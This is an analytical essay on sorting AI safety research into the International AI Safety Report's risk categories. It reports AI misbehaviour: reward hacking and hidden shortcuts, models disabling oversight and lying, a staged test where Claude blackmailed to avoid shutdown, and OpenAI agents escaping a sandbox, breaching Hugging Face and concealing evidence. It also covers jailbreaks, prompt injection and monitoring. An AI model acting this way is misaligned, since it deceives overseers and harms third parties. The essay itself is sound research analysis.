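*Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (Irpan, Turner and colleagues, 2025) addresses two problems in which a model may answer a plain question correctly but go wrong when the prompt contains something irrelevant. The model may agree that 2 + 2 is 5 if the user says they like that answer. A user who asks for realistic fiction about building a bomb may get instructions that the model would refuse to give if asked directly.

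The remedy is the same in both cases. The researchers record how the model responds to the plain prompt, then train it to respond the same way when the prompt includes the extra text. They tried this with the model's written answers and with its internal activity. The two methods reduced sycophancy about equally, but training on written answers worked better against jailbreaks.

By the safety report's definitions, agreeing with a user's mistake is a malfunction, and helping someone who wants to build a bomb is malicious use. The difference is the user's intent, but the training method teaches the model to ignore the extra text whatever the user intends. Irpan and colleagues deliberately treat the two as one problem of consistency, so their motivation, though clear, covers two categories.

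*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), a paper from Anthropic and its fellows programme, has a longer list, with ten "alignment failures". Chen, Wen and Kirchner wanted to find out whether AI agents could do some alignment research by themselves. For each failure, they set five agents to work in parallel for up to 48 hours. The agents proposed training methods, tried them on small models and built on whatever scored best. For all ten failures, the top method also improved results on a test the agents had never seen.

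Six of the ten failures are malfunctions:

- sycophancy
- deception
- power-seeking
- unsupported claims
- hidden uncertainty
- reward hacking, which means exploiting a stand-in for a goal instead of doing what the user wants

Jailbreaks and prompt injection (hiding instructions in material that a model reads) are malicious use. The categories of the remaining two, social bias and privacy violations, depend on the report's edition. The January 2025 edition lists social bias as a malfunction and privacy violations as a systemic risk, so this one paper belongs in all three categories.

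The paper's main experiments could be split into tenths, since they dealt with one failure at a time. But Chen and colleagues also had agents work on all ten at once, using larger models, and that work can't be divided by harm. The stated motivation doesn't help sort the paper either. They wrote it to learn whether AI can speed up alignment research, and chose the ten failures partly because public tests for them already existed.

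At the other extreme, researchers may begin without a particular harm in mind. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, an interpretability paper published by Gurnee and colleagues in July 2026, starts from the question of why people are aware of some of their mental activity but not the rest. According to one theory in neuroscience, information becomes available for speech and deliberate reasoning when it enters a "global workspace" that many parts of the brain can use. Gurnee and colleagues looked for something similar in AI models.

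The researchers developed a tool that finds, for each word in a model's vocabulary, the pattern of internal activity that makes the model more likely to use that word later. While a model is working, the tool produces a short list of words, which may not appear in the prompt or the answer. When the researchers replaced the pattern for "spider" with the one for "ant" while a model was working out how many legs a web-spinning animal has, the answer changed from 8 to 6.

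Judged strictly by its motivation, this paper would fit none of the three categories, but its possible uses fit more than one. When a model read code containing a mistake, the tool picked up "ERROR", which might help with reliability. When the model read search results containing a prompt injection, the tool picked up "injection" and "fake", which might help against malicious use.

The company's own summary focuses more on misbehaviour by the model itself. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) describes a staged test in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 could blackmail an executive to avoid being shut down. The model never did so under normal conditions, but sometimes did when the researchers suppressed the internal patterns associated with the scenario being fake. Someone who read only that part of the summary would file the research under malfunctions, and probably under loss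 of control, but might not count it as safety research if they had read only the opening of the paper.

Delaney and colleagues' list of papers is public, so anyone could go through the 69 open ones in this way. Settling each paper would narrow the range by 1.25 percentage points, so getting it down to ten points would mean settling 61 of the 69. Papers like the one by Irpan and colleagues would stay open without a rule for work that spans categories.

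## How do reliability, bias and loss of control mix inside "malfunction"?

Even when a paper clearly belongs under malfunctions, readers can tell little from the label about the harm the paper addresses, because the category ranges from a chatbot that invents a discount fare to AI systems that nobody can bring back under control. Until 2026 it also had a section on bias.

### What the category contains

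Reliability is the extent to which a system functions as its developer or user intends. Bengio and colleagues group documented failures into five kinds:

- Hallucination: presenting false information as fact, such as court decisions that don't exist.
- Basic reasoning failure: getting a calculation or a simple cause and effect wrong.
- Out-of-distribution failure: making mistakes on unfamiliar inputs, for instance misclassifying an image because the lighting has changed.
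- Tool use failure: misusing other software, as when an agent sends a user's private photo to an outside tool.
- Multi-agent failure: agents getting in one another's way, for instance when each follows its own incentives and together they mismanage a shared resource.

Bengio and colleagues cite a study in which models gave potentially harmful answers to 19% of medical questions. Hallucinations generally became less likely during 2025, but no combination of methods makes systems dependable enough for critical uses.

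Bias means systematic errors that favour certain groups or worldviews, often with unfair results. In the January 2025 edition, Bengio described image generators that drew pilots as men and hairdressers as women, and language models that responded differently to African American Vernacular English than to standard American English. One major source of bias is training data that over-represents English and Western cultures. Researchers also know more about bias against some groups than others. At a prominent conference on fairness in 2023, studies were twice as likely to address race and gender as age.

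Loss of control would require three conditions at once. First, a system must be capable of undermining human control, for instance by deceiving its overseers, carrying out long plans or copying itself to other computers. Second, it must have a propensity to use those capabilities harmfully, perhaps because someone tells it to or because it is misaligned, meaning it tends to act against the intentions of its developers, its users or society. Third, people must deploy it in an environment that gives it the opportunity to do so. For example, an agent that can create new computing resources has opportunities that a customer service chatbot lacks.

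The table compares the three, based mainly on the 2025 and 2026 editions.

| | Reliability | Bias | Loss of control |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Severe outcomes | Injury or financial loss, for example after bad medical advice | People miss out on care, loans or jobs because of who they are | Human extinction, according to some experts, though others find this implausible |
| Evidence | Many documented cases | Many studies of what systems produce | Laboratory experiments, theoretical arguments and, since July 2026, a real incident that shares some features |
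| Who is harmed | Mostly users and the people they serve | Members of particular groups, including people who never used the system | Potentially everyone |
| Typical remedies | Looking up answers in a database, training for factual accuracy | More balanced data, regular audits | Interpretability, monitoring a model's reasoning, using AI to oversee other AI |

These remedies also need different staff. Connecting a chatbot to a database is ordinary product engineering. For bias, Bengio considered it essential to combine technical, legal and social expertise. Finding out whether a model might deceive its overseers is a job for alignment or interpretability researchers. This is an inference from the methods, and a company could give all three jobs to one team.

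### Human feedback

Training on human feedback is an example of how the three risks mix. If the people rating a chatbot's answers mark down mistakes and insults, the chatbot should make fewer of both. A product team might do this simply because customers prefer it, but it is also alignment research. In 2025, Bengio said that the growing use of human feedback had substantially reduced some forms of misalignment, such as unwanted offensive output.

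The method can also go wrong in ways that affect all three risks. In one experiment, researchers trained a system to summarise texts, using feedback from people who had limited time to judge the results. The summaries became more convincing but less accurate, and often included fake quotations that the raters believed were real. This is goal misspecification, because the training rewarded what the raters approved of, which wasn't quite what the researchers wanted.

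A fake quotation in a summary is a reliability problem for the reader, much like a fake court decision. But Bengio described the experiment in the section on loss of control, because a system that learns to fool its raters may be hard to oversee. Human feedback can also introduce bias, depending on how diverse the raters are. A paper on choosing better raters could therefore address any of the three risks.

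### Reward hacking

Reward hacking, or scoring well without achieving the intended goal, can be mundane. Suppose a programmer asks a coding agent to fix a program so that it passes a set of tests. The agent could write code that recognises those tests and returns the expected answers, so that the program passes but still doesn't work. For the programmer, this is a bug, and a paper on preventing it looks like reliability research.

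The same behaviour is more worrying when the test is meant to find out whether a model is dangerous. A score gained through a loophole is a poor guide to what the model can do or tends to do. Bengio and colleagues warn that dangerous capabilities or tendencies could then go undetected until the model is in use, which is why they discuss reward hacking under loss of control.

Fixing a reliability problem can increase the risk of losing control of a model. When developers penalise a model for taking shortcuts, it may learn to hide them instead of doing the task properly. A paper might therefore report fewer visible shortcuts, and so appear to improve reliability, even though its method makes the remaining shortcuts harder to catch. In a tally by risk category, it would still count as one more paper on malfunctions.

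The abstract may not help much either. Someone who wants better software and someone who worries about loss of control could run identical experiments and both write "We reduce reward hacking in coding agents."

### Hallucination and honesty

Research on hallucination and research on honesty have different aims because a false statement isn't always dishonest. A model that gives a wrong date may lack the right one, or it may have the right one available and be misleading the user.

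It is often hard to tell from an answer alone which of these happened. Bengio and colleagues define deception as behaviour that "systematically produces false beliefs in others". They refer only to a system's observable outputs and their effects, and assume nothing about what the system experiences. A chatbot that confidently gives every customer the same false refund policy might meet this definition, though most people would call the error a hallucination.

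Some methods also overlap. Researchers can train a model to express uncertainty when it is likely to be wrong, which should reduce hallucinations and give users a more honest picture of what it knows. Chen, Wen and Kirchner's AI agents looked for training methods to reduce both unsupported claims and deception.

Other methods are more specific. With retrieval-augmented generation, a system looks up information in an external database and uses it in its answer. This can correct a wrong date, but wouldn't necessarily stop a model from giving a false account of its own actions. In one laboratory test, researchers told models to achieve a goal "at all costs". The models disabled a simulated oversight mechanism and then made false statements about what they had done. Retrieval would not have helped, because the models already had the relevant facts.

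A paper that only adds a database can reasonably go under reliability, and a paper about models that lie to their overseers can go under loss of control. Papers on how models express uncertainty are harder to place.

### Where bias goes without its own section

Bias hasn't quite disappeared from the 2026 edition. Bengio and colleagues list "inaccurate and biased medical information" among their examples of hallucination.

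Reliability and bias already overlapped in 2025. That year's International AI Safety Report cited the same study under reliability, as an example of inaccurate medical information, and under bias, as evidence of racial bias in clinical settings. Its bias section also gave the example of a model meant to help expectant mothers in rural Malawi, which would not work as expected if its training data came from mothers in urban Canada. That example would fit the 2026 description of an out-of-distribution failure just as well.

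One problem with counting all research on bias as research on reliability is that a biased system may work as its developer intends. Some political bias, for example, comes from filters that companies add deliberately to rule out certain outputs. If reliability means doing what the developer or user intended, such a system may be reliable and still treat some viewpoints unfairly.

Second, making a system less biased can make it less accurate. Google's Gemini once depicted German soldiers from the Second World War as ethnically diverse, possibly because its developers had tried to ensure diversity in images without foreseeing such requests. Bengio noted in 2025 that reducing bias often doesn't reduce accuracy much. But a single number for "reliability and bias" would hide the conflict where it does occur.

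Leaving bias out would be worse for a tally of developers' work. Strauss and colleagues found that bias was much less prominent in corporate than in academic research, and a scheme that omitted it couldn't show whether that has changed.

### Two developers with the same total

Here is an invented example of what the broad category can hide. Two developers each publish 100 papers on malfunctions.

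| Risk | Developer A | Developer B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reliability | 70 | 10 |
| Bias | 20 | 10 |
| Loss of control | 10 | 80 |
| Total malfunctions | 100 | 100 |

A tally by the report's three categories would give both developers the same score, even though B has published eight times as many papers on loss of control as A, and A has published seven times as many on reliability as B. A total of 100 malfunction papers could include anywhere from 0 to 100 on loss of control.

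Now suppose that A publishes another 50 papers on reducing errors in the code its chatbot writes. Its total of malfunction papers rises to 150, 50% more than B's, but the share about loss of control falls from 10% to under 7%. The new papers may benefit users a great deal, but A would probably have done much of this work anyway, because customers pay for code that runs. A reader who took the total as a measure of A's concern about dangerous AI would be misled.

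The choice of edition also affects the comparison. If someone used the 2026 list and dropped papers on bias because the list doesn't name it, A would have 80 papers and B would have 90. B would then appear to do more work on malfunctions than A, although neither had changed its research.

Giving more weight to more severe risks wouldn't solve the problem, because the choice of weights would determine the result. Experts disagree about whether extinction through loss of control is plausible, so a paper on loss of control could reasonably count for as much as one on hallucination or for a thousand times as much.

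Real counts differ in a similar way. The nine papers in Delaney and colleagues' count that are clearly about malfunctions concern problems such as power-seeking and deceptiveness, whereas Strauss and colleagues also included everyday reliability. Malfunction totals based on the two counts would therefore measure quite different things.

### The agent incidents of 2026

The 2026 International AI Safety Report separates loss of control from other malfunctions by whether people can regain control. It reserves the term for scenarios in which regaining control is extremely costly or impossible, and it discusses current cases of AI behaving in unintended ways under reliability.

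Several incidents in the summer of 2026 tested this line well. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating escaped their restricted test environment, reached the internet and, without being told to, broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The agents were trying to cheat on the evaluation and went to great lengths to conceal the evidence, according to a brief by the UN's scientific panel on AI, quoted in Common Dreams' *After OpenAI Cyberattack, UN Panel Warns Current Guardrails Are 'Unraveling'*. Two other developers then made their own disclosures, according to 80,000 Hours' *'Warning shots' for AI*.

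People stopped the agents, and the known damage was limited. Scientific American reported that, according to Hugging Face, the intruder had accessed several credentials and a limited set of internal datasets. If loss of control means that people cannot regain control, this incident does not qualify. It would go under reliability, along with arithmetic errors and invented court decisions.

In the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), panel co-chair Bengio said that three conditions for loss of control had come together "in a real system, not a laboratory": a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue it and an environment that allowed it.

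These two answers are compatible, because the conditions are necessary for loss of control but may not be sufficient. The agents were capable enough to break into another company's systems, but they may not have been capable enough to keep operating once people tried to shut them down. Even so, the incident resembled the scenarios in the section on loss of control much more than it resembled a misclassified photograph.

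The UN panel defines loss of control differently, as a situation in which people cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous AI system. The situation need not be permanent or very hard to reverse. While the agents were inside Hugging Face's systems, their developer was evidently not constraining them, so one could argue that the incident met this definition for a time. The panel itself separates what the incident shows from what might happen with more capable agents, and doesn't predict severe loss of control. 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation that considers this the world's most pressing problem, says in the title of its piece that "we are losing control of AI agents", but acknowledges that the incidents did no significant damage.

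Damage and reversibility are separate. Bengio pointed out in 2025 that computer viruses have long been able to spread almost irreversibly without collapsing the internet. A fairly harmless agent that nobody could delete might therefore count as loss of control, while a disastrous breach that engineers could end by switching off a server would not.

People also have to know about a problem before they can regain control. Hugging Face reported the intrusion five days before OpenAI confirmed that its agents were responsible. Verma (2026) argues in *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them* that the ability to detect loss of control has not kept up with AI's capabilities. If so, an incident could look controllable mainly because no one has discovered the rest of it.

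The biggest difficulty in sorting papers is that the line depends on how an incident ends, and a paper has no such outcome. A better way to isolate agents during tests, for example, might prevent a brief breach by one model and a permanent escape by a later one. The UN panel reads the July incident both ways. Its default explanation is a failure to follow basic cybersecurity practices, but its graver concern is that current training can lead agents to adopt goals of their own and conceal what they do. OpenAI, which called the incident a "warning shot", says that preventing others will take work on alignment, control and security.

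The incidents also show why the date of one of the report's best-known findings matters. Bengio and colleagues wrote that current systems lacked the capabilities for loss of control, based on evidence published before December 2025. Bengio had reported in January 2025 that experts agreed on the same conclusion. The July incident doesn't prove it wrong, because the agents did not escape for good. But the finding is weak evidence about systems released since December 2025, so anyone who cites it should give its date.

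### Keep the category or split it?

One reason to keep malfunctions in a single category is that small and large failures often have the same causes. Astral Codex Ten's *The Hugging Face Incident*, a commentary, attributes the July breach to an AI that was too intent on succeeding at its task and did things its creators never intended. A coding agent that rigs its tests has much the same fault. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* identifies goal misgeneralisation in the incident, meaning that a system learned the wrong lesson from its training. In a harmless example, researchers rewarded a video-game agent for collecting a coin that was always in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old location.

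If these explanations are right, someone who studies the coin game may also be learning about the causes of dangerous behaviour. A strict division could make such research look irrelevant to loss of control. It could also encourage developers to describe ordinary product work in more dramatic terms to get credit for addressing the more serious risk.

Different kinds of malfunction also share many remedies. Bengio and colleagues describe proposals to make agents more reliable by monitoring how they interact with tools and with one another. Records from that monitoring would also help investigators work out how an agent had evaded oversight. With a single category for malfunctions, nobody has to decide whether reliability or control was the more important purpose.

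The best argument for splitting "malfunction" is that the failures may respond differently to progress. A system that makes random mistakes or lacks knowledge usually improves as it becomes more competent. But if a system is pursuing the wrong goal, the UN panel argues in its brief, better planning and problem-solving can make matters worse, because the system pursues that goal more effectively. Bengio and colleagues also cite early evidence that more capable systems seem more likely to find and exploit behaviours that their training rewards by mistake.

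Bengio noted in 2025 that systems typically generalise better with more feedback or a wider range of examples, so some kinds of misalignment may also shrink with more training. But a developer can make its products much more accurate without making them any easier to control, and a combined total wouldn't show this.

The brief's distinction is also easier to apply to papers than the question of whether people can regain control, because it depends on the kind of failure researchers study, not on how a future incident ends. It would group reward hacking with misalignment, even when the immediate result is just a broken program. Bias fits neither side well. It is systematic, unlike a random mistake, but a hiring tool can disadvantage women without pursuing a goal that conflicts with its user's. That is a reason to keep bias as a third group.

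Splitting the category seems better on balance, provided that a paper on a shared cause can count towards more than one risk. The counts would still be informative for the two invented developers. If half of A's 70 reliability papers also dealt with causes of loss of control, A would have between 10 and 45 papers relevant to that risk, depending on whether the shared ones counted. B would have at least 80 even without shared papers, and A would reach 80 only if all 70 of its reliability papers counted.

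## Which work falls between two categories?

Some papers name a clear harm but could still go in either of two main categories, and splitting malfunctions into smaller groups doesn't help place them. The choice depends either on whose intention counts or on whether the fault lies in an AI system or in the way people use it.

### Jailbreaks and prompt injection

Someone who jailbreaks a chatbot to get instructions for a weapon means to cause harm, so research on resisting jailbreaks seems to belong under malicious use. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), which sets out Google DeepMind's plan to prevent severe harm from artificial general intelligence (AGI), lists resistance to jailbreaks among its defences against misuse.

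But a jailbroken chatbot is also doing something its developer trained it not to do. Bengio and colleagues define reliability by what the developer or user intends, and in a jailbreak those intentions conflict. Their section on reliability mentions attackers whose inputs evade safeguards. Bengio had suggested in 2025 that goal misgeneralisation, in which a system learns the wrong lesson from its training, may explain why users can manipulate models into complying with harmful requests. If so, criminals who jailbreak a model are exploiting a malfunction.

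In a prompt injection, the user is the victim. For example, a user might ask an agent to summarise a web page that contains hidden instructions to forward the user's emails to a stranger. Bengio and colleagues cover such attacks in two boxes, one alongside cyberattacks and one alongside reliability. The second box refers back to the section on cyberattacks.

Research on prompt injection could reasonably count as work on malicious use, because it protects against hackers, or as work on malfunctions, because it makes agents more dependable. An agent that can't distinguish its user's instructions from other text it reads has a fault even if nobody exploits it. The earlier sorting of Chen, Wen and Kirchner's ten failures put both jailbreaks and prompt injection under malicious use, which assumes that the attacker's intention determines the category.

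### Cyberattacks that nobody requested

OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. The safety report covers this kind of attack under malicious use, but no person had told the agents to do it. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains the attack under headings such as "Misalignment in training and evaluation" and "Reward hacking and infrastructure tampering", which would make it a malfunction.

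According to Mynavi News' *OpenAIのAIはなぜHugging Faceを侵害したのか、詳細な調査結果を公表* (2026), one agent held back from running unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems until another agent urged it on, and it treated that message as permission. So this agent did have an instruction to attack, though not from a person.

The safeguards are harder to sort than the incident because they can address both malicious use and malfunctions. The protections on OpenAI's customer products can stop criminals, which puts them under malicious use. Mynavi News also reports OpenAI's view that these protections could have detected the attack, which counts as a malfunction, if the company had used them in its internal evaluations.

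Developers also use similar tools for both purposes. Kramár and colleagues built probes at Google DeepMind to catch people seeking help with cyberattacks. OpenAI uses probes to detect when an agent's behaviour drifts from what its developers intended, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. If the probes raise an alarm, other models examine the agent's reasoning and actions, and a person can step in.

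OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes sandboxing, monitoring, alignment and system-level controls as layers of protection whose importance changes between training and release. The company monitors its frontier models in most internal and external settings. A monitor that detects a model breaking into someone's network could be useful whether or not a customer asked for the break-in. Putting all this work under either malfunctions or malicious use would understate what OpenAI does about the other.

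### Loss of control on purpose

A person could also cause loss of control deliberately. In 2025, Bengio described how someone with a capable enough system might instruct it to resist interference and ignore all later requests. They might do this to cause harm, to protect the system from outsiders, or because they believe humanity should hand control to superior AI.

Both full editions of the safety report discuss the possibility of someone telling an AI system to take over, and they place it under malfunctions, although the system would be doing what it was told. "Malicious use" isn't a perfect fit either, since a person who thinks AI ought to take over may not see the result as harmful.

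The placement matters because Bengio found little work on safeguards against deliberate loss of control. That gap would be fairly easy to see if this work were placed under malicious use, but placing it under malfunctions would hide the gap behind the much larger body of research on unintended loss of control.

The table applies three possible rules to these cases. The assignments are this reference's own and assume that a user, not the developer, causes the deliberate loss of control.

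| Case | Malicious use if any person wanted the outcome | Malfunction if the developer didn't want it | Malfunction if the user didn't want it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Jailbreak | Malicious use | Malfunction | Malicious use |
| Prompt injection | Malicious use | Malfunction | Malfunction |
| Unrequested cyberattack | Malfunction | Malfunction | Malfunction |
| Deliberate loss of control | Malicious use | Malfunction | Malicious use |

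Only the unrequested cyberattack stays in one category. The rule based on the developer's intention is the least useful. Developers rarely want their customers to commit crimes, so under that rule nearly all research on misuse safeguards would count as research on malfunctions.

Work that reduces one category of risk can also increase another. In *Misalignment or misuse?*, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) argue that many current alignment techniques plausibly increase the risk of catastrophic misuse. A system that follows people's intentions more faithfully may be more useful to someone who intends harm. They think alignment methods without this drawback are possible in principle. But a tally would count each alignment paper toward malfunctions and subtract nothing from malicious use, even if the paper's technique increases the risk of misuse.

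### Sycophancy and overreliance

Suppose a user misreads a contract and a sycophantic chatbot agrees with the mistake. This looks like a malfunction, since the user presumably wanted to know what the contract meant. But people also like being agreed with. Bengio and colleagues distinguish between what users want in the moment and what they say they want after thought, so even knowing one user's intention may not be enough to tell whether the system failed.

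Bengio and colleagues discuss sycophancy under manipulation and again under human autonomy, which they class as a systemic risk. In the autonomy section, they worry that answers tailored to users' preferences can make it harder for people to reach informed decisions. One bad answer about a contract does little damage to society, but hundreds of millions of people use these systems, so the harm could add up.

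Google DeepMind's paper on consistency training, by Irpan and colleagues, treats sycophancy as a fault in the model. If the paper goes under malfunctions, the relevant result is that the model gives in to users less often. If it goes under systemic risks, readers might expect evidence that this helps people make better decisions, which an experiment on models can't provide.

Overreliance, or trusting a system too much, covers two different problems. In an experiment with 2,784 participants, people who labelled data with AI help were less likely to correct the AI's mistakes when doing so took extra effort. This harm starts with a wrong suggestion, so a more accurate system would reduce it. In a clinical study, doctors became about 6% worse at detecting tumours without AI after three months of using it, a harm that can occur even if the AI makes no mistakes.

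A paper on reducing errors fits best under malfunctions, even if its introduction mentions overreliance. Research on maintaining people's skills fits better under systemic risks, as does work on "reliance drills", which organisations can use to check whether employees depend too much on AI. Studies of emotional reliance on chatbots could fit either category, depending on whether the product or the pattern of use is to blame.

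### Active and passive loss of control

The safety report describes two ways of losing control. In active loss of control, an AI system undermines human control, for instance by hiding its actions or resisting shutdown. In passive loss of control, people hand over important decisions and stop overseeing them effectively. This can happen because the decisions are too fast or complex to follow, or because people trust the system. Competition can push companies and governments to delegate more than they otherwise would.

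A bank might let an AI system approve loans so quickly that nobody reviews them. Even if the system never malfunctions, after a few years the bank may no longer have staff who could take the work back.

The January 2025 edition described both active and passive loss of control under malfunctions, but mostly discussed the active kind. The 2026 edition restricts that section to active cases and says it partly discusses scenarios similar to the passive ones under human autonomy, a systemic risk. A paper about the bank's problem could therefore move from malfunctions to systemic risks just because someone sorted it by the newer edition.

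Shah and colleagues count "unintended, active loss of control" as misalignment, one of the two risk areas their paper focuses on. Passive loss of control driven by competition seems to fall under their "structural risks", which they leave out of scope. These are harms that no change to one person's behaviour, or to one system's alignment or safety controls, would have prevented.

If passive loss of control counts as a malfunction, the paper leaves part of the malfunction category uncovered. If it counts as a systemic risk, the paper covers loss of control more fully but does little to address systemic risks directly. A tally that combined active and passive cases could credit Google DeepMind for work on passive cases, which its researchers explicitly set aside.

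*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) also focuses on unintended cases of active loss of control, which Bengio said had received the most attention from researchers. A high count of work on loss of control is therefore weak evidence that anyone is working on the passive kind.

Some research could help with both categories of risk. A method that explains a system's decisions might expose behaviour the system was concealing, or let the bank's staff start reviewing loans again.

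### Manipulation and mass persuasion

When a political group uses a chatbot to write propaganda, that is malicious use, but when a chatbot nudges millions of users towards the same opinions without anyone planning it, that looks more like a systemic risk.

Bengio and colleagues cite one experiment under malicious use as evidence that AI can influence people, and under human autonomy as evidence that people rely on AI too readily. In the experiment, 1,506 participants wrote about social media with the help of biased AI suggestions, which shifted their beliefs by 13 percentage points. Fewer than 30% noticed the bias. An experiment like this can show how much a biased tool affects people, but not whether the bias in a real product would be deliberate.

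The distinction matters more for remedies. Shah and colleagues' defences against misuse include monitoring for attempted misuse and restricting access to a system. These might stop a propagandist, but not a product that influences people as a side effect of its training.

Some unplanned influence would not be structural under Shah and colleagues' definition. If one companion app fosters dependence because its developer optimised it for engagement, changing that app might solve the problem. Changing one app would not be enough if every app has to be optimised for engagement or lose its users to competitors.

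AI companies have investigated attempts to use their models for influence operations and, according to Bengio and colleagues, found little evidence that people shared the content widely. A developer could publish many such investigations without ever studying how its own chatbot affects ordinary users, and a single count for "manipulation" would hide that gap. Advertising is also hard to classify. Companies have begun to place sponsored content in chatbot conversations, and this content is meant to influence the user, but few people would call every advertisement malicious.

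### The system-safety objection

In *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms*, Dobbe (2025) criticises the January 2025 edition from the perspective of system safety, an engineering discipline that has dealt with hazards in software-based systems for decades. Dobbe argues that safety is a property of a whole system, including the people who operate the software and the procedures they follow, so engineers can assess an AI model's reliability by itself but not its safety.

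Dobbe gives two examples to show that reliability and safety differ. Facial recognition can be highly accurate and still harm people if someone uses it to marginalise a group. Weather forecasts can be wrong without endangering a flight, because crews get real-time measurements and pilots train for sudden changes.

Dobbe also objects to the report's description of malfunctions as causes of unintended harm, because it is unclear "whose intentions and responsibilities matter". Once developers know how a product tends to fail in use, they can foresee the harm. Dobbe thinks they should then be responsible for preventing it, instead of leaving inexperienced users to spot the problem.

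Some harms involve both a malfunction and a systemic risk. Suppose a hospital's doctors get worse at finding tumours because they rely on AI, which is a systemic risk, and then the AI misses a tumour, which is a malfunction. The patient is harmed because both happened, and the hospital might have prevented the harm by making doctors practise without the AI. The hospital's procedures don't fit either category well, since they are neither a fault in the AI nor an effect of its spread across society.

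The attack on Hugging Face gives Dobbe's argument some support. OpenAI's agents were misaligned, but the company had also left its customer safeguards out of its internal evaluations. Business Today reports that when OpenAI replayed the incident with its expanded monitoring, the system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents escaped, more than 30 hours before they had breached Hugging Face. OpenAI ran this test itself, already knowing what the agents had done, but the result suggests that the outcome of the incident depended on more than the model.

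Defenders of the three categories can reply that a tally only has to record which harm a piece of work is meant to reduce. Putting a paper on tumour detection under malfunctions doesn't imply that a hospital could safely use the improved model. Shah and colleagues are similarly practical in grouping risks by the kind of measures that could reduce them, and they warn that their risk areas overlap and don't cover everything. They leave structural risks aside partly because these often require new norms or institutions, which an AI developer can't easily create.

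System-safety methods can also be used within a risk category. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) applies them to loss of control. The 2026 safety report, which lists Dobbe among its informal reviewers, also covers the deployment setting in its section on loss of control, including how critical it is, what resources the system can reach, and what the system is permitted to do.

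Sorting research by purpose works well for studies of models, but less well for studies of the settings where they are used. A study of how often doctors should practise without AI could go under malfunctions if its purpose is to help doctors catch the AI's mistakes, or under systemic risks if its purpose is to preserve their skills. A hospital would probably want the study for both reasons, so it could fit either category.

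## Which systemic risks do developers work on, and which do they barely touch?

Among the systemic risks, developers' research is easiest to find on the labour market. Anthropic publishes a lot about it, though nearly all of this work measures the risk rather than reducing it. The two full editions of the safety report list six other systemic risks between them: human autonomy, privacy, copyright, the environment, market concentration (with single points of failure) and the global research divide. Companies have spent a lot of money on some of these without publishing much research.

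### The labour market

The Anthropic Economic Index is a series of reports on how people use Claude, Anthropic's AI model. For the January 2026 edition, Anthropic (2026) had Claude read anonymised transcripts and answer set questions, such as how complex the task was, whether Claude succeeded, and how much the user left to its judgement. The researchers also match the tasks to occupations to get a rough map of the jobs in which people use AI.

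For the June edition, Anthropic (2026) replaced the seven-day samples of earlier editions with continuous sampling. It also surveyed about 9,700 Claude users about their work and linked their answers to a sample of up to 20 sessions per person. Nearly six in ten respondents expected AI to be able to do a larger share of their work within a year. Early-career workers were the most concerned about losing their jobs, but the people who delegated most to Claude were the most optimistic about their pay and job security.

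The respondents were not representative of the workforce. About 30% had computer or mathematical jobs, compared with 4% of American workers. The researchers also left out infrequent users, which may have excluded people who had already lost jobs to AI. The optimism of people who delegate heavily is also hard to interpret, since people who feel secure in their jobs may be more willing to hand over parts of them.

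In October 2026, Anthropic's economists published *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026), a study of the company's own staff. It found that junior positions made up a shrinking share of technical hiring. The share fell from 27% to 9%, according to Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?* Over the same period, employees came to rely heavily on AI agents. By August, the agents that employees directed interactively were working six hours for every hour of human work.

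Wilmers and colleagues also tracked the same employees and found that their output rose as they adopted new AI tools. Human attention was now the limit, and even non-technical employees would have needed half their working week to read everything their agents produced. Business Today reports that agents spent about 80% of their session time waiting for a person to respond, and that the share of interactive sessions spent setting up and supervising AI rose from 10% to 22% in about six months.

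The share of junior hires can fall without their number falling. If a company hired 27 juniors among 100 recruits one year and 27 among 300 the next, the share would drop from 27% to 9%. Anthropic is also an unusual employer because it sells the tools in question. Still, this is direct evidence of the kind of change Bengio and colleagues worry about, from a company with little to gain by publicising it.

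Anthropic has also modelled the American economy up to 2030. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic's Misuse Dossier And 2030 Economic Model* (2026) describes three scenarios, which the economists stress are not forecasts. In the model, when AI fully automates a task, the wages for that task go to the owners of capital instead of workers. The results depend on how many tasks AI can do, how widely firms use it, and how often it replaces workers rather than helping them.

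In the modest scenario, GDP ends up 1.6% higher than it would be without AI, and unemployment barely changes. In the extreme scenario, GDP ends up 32.4% higher, but unemployment reaches 11.9%. Wages in cognitive occupations, such as management and office work, end up 11.5% lower than they would be without AI, while other wages end up 33.6% higher. Labour's share of income drops from 60% to 45.2%.

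If labour's share would have stayed at 60% without AI, total labour income in the extreme scenario would be 1.324 × 45.2 ÷ 60, or about 99.7% of what it would otherwise have been. The economy would be almost a third larger, but workers as a group would earn about the same, and practically the whole gain would go to capital. In the middle scenario, where GDP is 8.3% higher and labour's share is 56.1%, workers as a group would gain a little over 1%. These are this reference's calculations, not results that the economists reported.

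### Measuring and reducing

These projects measure the risk AI poses to jobs, but none of them reduces it. A junior programmer could learn from a perfect index of job exposure that AI was about to take over most of her tasks. She would still need a new job, new skills or financial support, and someone other than the index's researchers would have to provide them.

Anthropic's *Economics* page describes a team that "studies and monitors" the effects of AI, and that publishes and funds research to help policymakers and the public prepare. NDTV Profit reports that in the extreme scenario, the economists' remedy is a transfer worth roughly 9% of GDP, about as much as Social Security and Medicare combined. Jack Clark, one of Anthropic's founders, told NPR that "policymakers should get ready to spend" (*A new Anthropic model seeks to test how AI could impact*, 2026).

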